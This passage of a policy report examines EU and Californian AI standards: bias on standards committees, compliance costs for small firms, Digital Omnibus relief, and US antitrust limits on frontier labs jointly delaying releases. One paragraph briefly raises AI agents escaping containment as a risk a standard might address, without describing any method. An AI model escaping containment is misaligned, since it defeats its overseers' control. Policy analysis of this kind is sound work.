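Critics can accept all of this and still worry about bias, because the person who supplies the technical knowledge may also prefer a particular outcome. Suppose a committee is deciding how quickly a human operator must be able to stop a robot. An engineer says that two seconds is unrealistic and proposes five. The proposal may reflect the physics of braking, or the engineer may have made it because their employer sells a robot that takes four. Someone would have to know who the employer is to suspect bias,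 and would need technical knowledge to tell whether the longer limit is justified.

Other questions in the same standard are not technical. Engineers can estimate how many qualified applicants a hiring tool wrongly rejects, but their training does not equip them to decide how many such rejections are acceptable. Expertise would therefore justify giving company experts a majority in a group that designs test methods, but not in one that sets limits on risk to the public.

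Corporate Europe Observatory has shown that companies are probably well represented on the committee, but not that they made the standards worse. Proving bias would require comparing what companies proposed with what the committee adopted. Confidentiality rules prevent outsiders from making that comparison, and they also prevent CEN and CENELEC from proving their critics wrong.

The Commission's review provides some protection. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act even though accepting it would have saved certified companies much work. But a reviewer who compares a standard with the law can do little about a lenient choice when the law itself is vague, as it is on accuracy, so it matters more for such choices who took part in writing the standard.

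The problem would be harder for frontier models, because a handful of developers hold much of the relevant knowledge. If the Commission requested a standard on containing AI agents, the people who best understood how agents escape would probably work for the companies that had to pay for containment. The Code of Practice dealt with this by having independent experts write the text after hearing from companies. A standards committee could similarly ask company engineers which controls are feasible, then let people with no stake in where a risk limit is set draft it.

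## What standards cost smaller firms and what competition law forbids

Large companies can usually meet a standard more easily than small ones, whoever drafts it. Much of the work of setting up a quality management system is the same for 50 employees as for 5,000, and the smaller company has less revenue to pay for it. Critics therefore suspect that AI standards protect the biggest companies from competition. That suspicion is reasonable for firms that sell AI products for regulated uses, but less so for frontier developers, because compliance is not their main cost. Competition law limits how far leading developers can use a standard against their rivals. It may also stop them from agreeing to release dangerous models more slowly.

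### Which smaller firms the laws exempt

California gives new frontier developers considerable relief, because only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework. The EU offers hardly any, because the AI Act's safety duties depend on the model. A start-up with 30 employees has the same Article 55 duties as Google if its model is above the computing threshold.

SB 53 does not cover a company that builds on another developer's model unless the company trains a frontier model itself. But if it sells a high-risk product in the EU, such as a tool for ranking job applicants, it must meet the EU's requirements for such products whatever its size. EU law only simplifies some of the paperwork for smaller firms.

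An open-weight developer publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. The AI Act excuses providers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless the models pose systemic risk. California applies the same thresholds whether or not the weights are public.

These exemptions don't bind customers or insurers, which can still require an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate by contract, even from a twelve-person company that makes note-taking software. An open-weight developer has no contract with most people who download its model, but a cloud company may want test results before it offers the model to paying customers.

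The AI Act also requires some of these contracts. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, suppliers of components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access the provider will get. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. This requirement helps a small recruitment company get information from a large developer, but a small open-weight laboratory could receive the same request from hundreds of companies.

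### What a quality management system costs

Much of the European debate relies on a cost estimate from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the think tank CEPS carried out with two consultancies. The study describes a company with 100 employees and no quality management system that wants to sell one high-risk AI product.

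| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Setting up the quality management system | €80,100–160,100 |
| Outside audit of that system | €32,550–65,100 |
| Setting up and auditing an information security system | €62,550 |
| Staff training and system documentation | €4,800 |
| Documentation and outside review of the product | €13,000–37,500 |
| **Total one-off cost** | **€193,000–330,050** |
| Yearly audit and oversight | €71,400 |

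A company that already has a quality management system would pay €117,750 to €174,800 to upgrade it and bring the product to market. Making the product itself meet the Act's requirements costs extra, about €29,000 for a system that costs €170,000 to develop.

These figures rest on thin evidence. They come mainly from Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, who drew on his experience with medical devices. The researchers showed them to a workshop, where six of 11 respondents called them the most realistic. Most of the yearly cost is the salary of one full-time employee at €32 an hour, which workshop participants thought too low for AI specialists. Doubling the wage to €64 an hour would raise that salary from €62,400 to €124,800 a year.

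Other choices raise the estimate. The researchers included the information security system, which makes up between a fifth and a third of the one-off total, because they expected it to become best practice, not because the law required it. They also counted the full-time employee as a cost for companies that already had a quality management system, although they wrote that such companies would bear this cost anyway. They did not estimate the cost of delayed sales.

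The study predates both the final AI Act and EN 18286, so it can't show what that standard costs. Published prices for ISO/IEC 42001 certification aren't a reliable substitute, because they mostly come from certifiers and consultants selling their services.

### The argument over €400,000

Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, put the cost of a quality management system at "at least €400,000". That would be 40% of a year's profit for a company with €10 million in turnover and a 10% margin. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had earlier put the compliance cost for a small business at "up to €400,000".

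CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) objects that the full cost falls only on companies that make high-risk systems and have no quality management system yet. It suggests that the Center may have reached its figure by adding a year's maintenance to the highest set-up cost. But the study it defends makes the same calculation, which gives €264,400 to €401,450 for the first year. The Center's figure is therefore a fair upper limit for the first year, and Voss is wrong to treat it as a minimum. In later years, his example company would lose about 7% of its profit.

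The Commission left the cost of a quality management system out of its official impact assessment. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said including it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had one. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, warn readers not to confuse the impact assessment with the study behind it. The staff's assumption is plausible for makers of medical devices, but a new software company is unlikely to have such a system already, so the official figure omits the expense most likely to deter newcomers.

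### How the burden changes with size

The study assumes that about half of most set-up costs are fixed and that the rest grows with the number of employees. On that assumption, a company with 50 employees would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year. That is only about a fifth less than a company twice its size would pay, and about 60% more per employee.

The next table applies the highest estimate for a company of 100 employees to three invented companies.

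| Yearly revenue | First year (€401,450) | Each later year (€71,400) |
|---|---|---|
| €5 million | 8.0% of revenue | 1.4% |
| €40 million | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| €10 billion | 0.004% | 0.0007% |

The largest company would pay more in practice, since it has more sites and products. But even if its system cost a hundred times as much, it would spend only 0.4% of its revenue on it in the first year.

For a frontier developer that spends $100 million on training, €401,450 is less than half a percent of the training bill. Such a company would worry much more about state-of-the-art tests, protecting its weights and losing sales while it waits for an outside evaluator. The need for computing power would probably keep more newcomers out of frontier development than any quality management standard.

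### Whether incumbents gain from higher costs

Economists call it "raising rivals' costs" when a company accepts a burden because it hurts competitors more. For AI standards to work this way, compliance must first cost small firms more relative to their revenue. The estimates above support this, although the researchers partly built it into their model. A 2018 survey they cite suggests something similar for the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Nine in ten small and medium-sized companies in Dublin spent €5,000 preparing for it, while more than four in ten larger ones spent over €20,000. A company with 50 times the revenue may therefore have paid only a few times as much.

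Rivals must also have no way to avoid the cost except leaving the market. Some stakeholders told the European Commission's researchers that they might stay away from regulated AI altogether. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the GDPR took effect and that the entry of new apps fell by half. This shows that compliance costs can change who enters a software market, although the evidence concerns privacy law rather than AI standards, and the public may lose nothing when an app that misused personal data disappears.

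An incumbent profits from a standard that drives out a rival only if it gains more than the standard costs it. If the standard costs the incumbent €2 million and the rival's customers bring it €5 million of extra profit, the incumbent gains €3 million. If those customers go to another large company, the incumbent loses €2 million. Using a standard to drive out rivals is therefore riskier in a market with several strong competitors, unless they act together.

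Proving that incumbents intended standards to favour them takes more evidence than showing that standards have this effect, and the existing evidence is mixed. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill that requires yearly audits, but Meta refused to sign the EU's Code, and technology trade associations opposed a version of SB 813. The organisation for small firms led the group that wrote EN 18286. Standards may well favour large companies that never sought the advantage, so lawmakers who care about competition should look at the effect rather than the motive.

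### How a standard can help a newcomer

Standards can also make entry cheaper. Without EN 18286, a start-up would have to work out what the AI Act's quality management rules mean in practice, or pay lawyers to do it. Following the standard gives it a ready method and the presumption of conformity. A certificate can also reassure a hospital that has never heard of the company, whereas a well-known competitor may not need one.

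Good evidence on these benefits is lacking for AI, but researchers have studied how other industries use the general quality standard ISO 9001 and its predecessors. *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (Terlaak and King, 2006) found that American manufacturing plants grew faster after certification, especially where buyers had trouble learning about suppliers. Better operations did not explain the growth, which suggests that buyers were responding to the certificate. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared California companies that had adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that had not, nearly 1,000 in all. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster.

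Well-run companies may be more likely to seek certification, and matching similar companies only partly corrects for this. These companies also chose the standard, presumably because they expected to benefit from it. The results therefore support the case for voluntary certificates, but they provide little evidence of how a standard affects a small company that has to comply and gains no customers by doing so.

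### Relief for small and mid-sized firms

The Digital Omnibus reduces some of the burden on small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and small mid-caps. Mondaq (2026) describes small mid-caps as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Both groups may submit technical documentation on a simplified form, which outside assessors must accept. Their quality management systems may be proportionate to their size, provided the level of protection stays the same.

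Only SMEs may also meet some quality management requirements in a simplified way, which previously only the smallest of them could do. The text gives mid-caps only the general rule on proportionality, although Mondaq suggests that they get the same simplified option. SMEs with partner or linked enterprises don't qualify either. Under the EU's definition, a 25% shareholding can make the shareholder a partner enterprise, so a start-up that sells 30% of its shares to a large cloud company could lose the option. The Commission still has to specify in guidelines which requirements an SME may simplify.

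Mid-caps also get a lower limit on many fines. For breaches with a maximum of €15 million or 3% of turnover, the lower figure now applies to them rather than the higher. A mid-cap with €100 million in turnover faces a maximum fine of €3 million instead of €15 million. None of this changes the safety duties for frontier models or stops a customer from demanding a full certificate.

Public money could help small firms more directly. EU grants already pay for their representatives to take part in drafting standards, and according to the European Commission, funding for the four recognised interest organisations grew between 2015 and 2023. But these grants don't cover the cost of audits. Participants in the workshop held for the Commission's cost study suggested shared quality management platforms and pointed to Singapore, which subsidises testing for small firms. Both measures would reduce the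 cost of meeting a standard without weakening it.

### Two American cases on abuse of standards

Competition law covers the most direct way to raise a rival's costs, which is to manipulate the standard itself. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), Hydrolevel, a small company, had begun selling a safety device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the dominant manufacturer was vice-chairman of the society's committee on the relevant code. He and the chairman helped draft an inquiry to the society, and the chairman's reply implied that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe. The manufacturer's salespeople then used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device.

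The US Supreme Court held the society liable because the two men had acted with its apparent authority, even though the society had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The Court thought that liability would encourage standards bodies to prevent such abuse.

In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a producer of plastic conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, wanted the National Electrical Code to allow its product. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association that publishes the code and vote against the proposal, which failed by four votes. The steel companies argued that because many states adopted the code as law, they were in effect petitioning the government, which competition law permits. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the association was a private body whose members included companies with an interest in restraining competition.

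Companies may still vote for the standard they honestly prefer and jointly lobby a legislature for it. *Allied Tube* doesn't make every one-sided committee illegal, so Corporate Europe Observatory's count of JTC 21 members would prove very little in an American court without evidence of abuse.

### Protection for standards bodies

After *Hydrolevel*, a standards body could face ruinous damages for its volunteers' actions. The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 reduced that risk. Courts must judge a qualifying body's standards work under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harms. If the body notifies the federal antitrust agencies of its work, its liability is limited to actual damages instead of the usual triple amount.

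To qualify for the act's protection, a standards body must have open and balanced procedures, allow appeals and make decisions by consensus. The act does not protect the companies that take part, so a developer that abuses a committee can owe triple damages even when the standards body that runs the committee does not.

Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard will normally raise no competition concern if anyone may take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, nobody is obliged to comply, and outsiders can use the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A standard that fails to meet one of these conditions is not automatically illegal, but the Commission would have to look at its effects.

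### A standard that delays releases

In a hypothetical case, five AI developers that together hold 90% of the market form a private standards group. They agree not to release any model that scores above a certain level on a cyberattack test until an outside laboratory has examined it for 90 days. They do not invite a smaller sixth developer to join.

In the United States, the agreement's main problem is that competitors have promised to hold back products. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts usually condemn agreements to limit output "per se", meaning without considering any justification. The Supreme Court repeated this rule in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), but it applied the rule of reason, which allows justifications, because college teams need some common rules to have a sport at all. AI laboratories can sell models without agreeing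 on anything, so they would have trouble relying on the same exception.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous work. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", the main US competition statute. The laboratories would do better to argue that testing gives customers a more reliable product and helps them compare models. That argument fits the test method well but is less convincing for a promise to wait 90 days.

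If the delay binds only the five members, the sixth developer gains three months to win their customers, so it has little basis for a complaint. Customers who have to wait for a better model have a stronger claim. The sixth developer's claim becomes stronger if the five persuade cloud companies to host only models that meet the standard. If it cannot get its model tested, or if a rival's employee writes the opinion rejecting its containment method, the case begins to resemble *Hydrolevel*.

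The 2004 act would probably not help, because a closed group of five is neither open nor balanced. Even if the group qualified, the laboratories themselves would still be exposed to antitrust liability.

EU law gives the agreement's members a somewhat better chance. The agreement fails the Commission's conditions because it is closed and compliance is mandatory, but the members could ask for an exemption. They would have to prove that the standard brings real benefits, that consumers get a fair share of them, that the restriction is indispensable, and that competition survives. Preventing cyberattacks could count as a benefit for customers as well as everyone else. The 90-day wait might be the hardest part to defend, because it is not indispensable if testers normally finish in 30 days.

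The laboratories could reduce the risk in both jurisdictions by opening the group to all developers, publishing the test and letting each company decide alone whether to delay. But then any of them could release a model early to get ahead of the others. According to Felstead, the commitment, verification and penalties that might make a pause work would also prove an illegal agreement. As a compromise, each laboratory could sign a separate contract with a shared auditor. This would be easier to defend but would still carry risk, because one company's failed test could hold back another company's product.

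### Whether to create a safe harbour

The risk of a lawsuit may already discourage cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. An earlier article by Felstead in Lawfare suggests that fear of regulators may be the reason, though companies also have commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from competitors. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies also share information about attempts to copy their models. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant, but not with unlawful collaboration* reports that the Justice Department's antitrust chief would not comment on that arrangement but said his office monitors such collaboration.

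In February 2026 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on new guidance about collaboration between competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for clear safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The International Center for Law & Economics notes in its comments that Anthropic has also said more clarity would help determine whether laboratories can collaborate on safety standards. Guidance would not be enough to protect laboratories that agreed to a delay, because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue. A statute requiring the delay would largely solve this problem, because laboratories would not be conspiring by complying with it.

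A broad safe harbour would also protect a standard that leading developers had designed to keep others out. Regulators could avoid this by protecting only standards that any developer can help write and use, with a right of appeal to someone independent of their competitors. They could also require evidence that any delay for testing lasts only as long as the testing takes. Leading developers could still agree on a demanding test under those conditions, but they would have to let other developers take it too.
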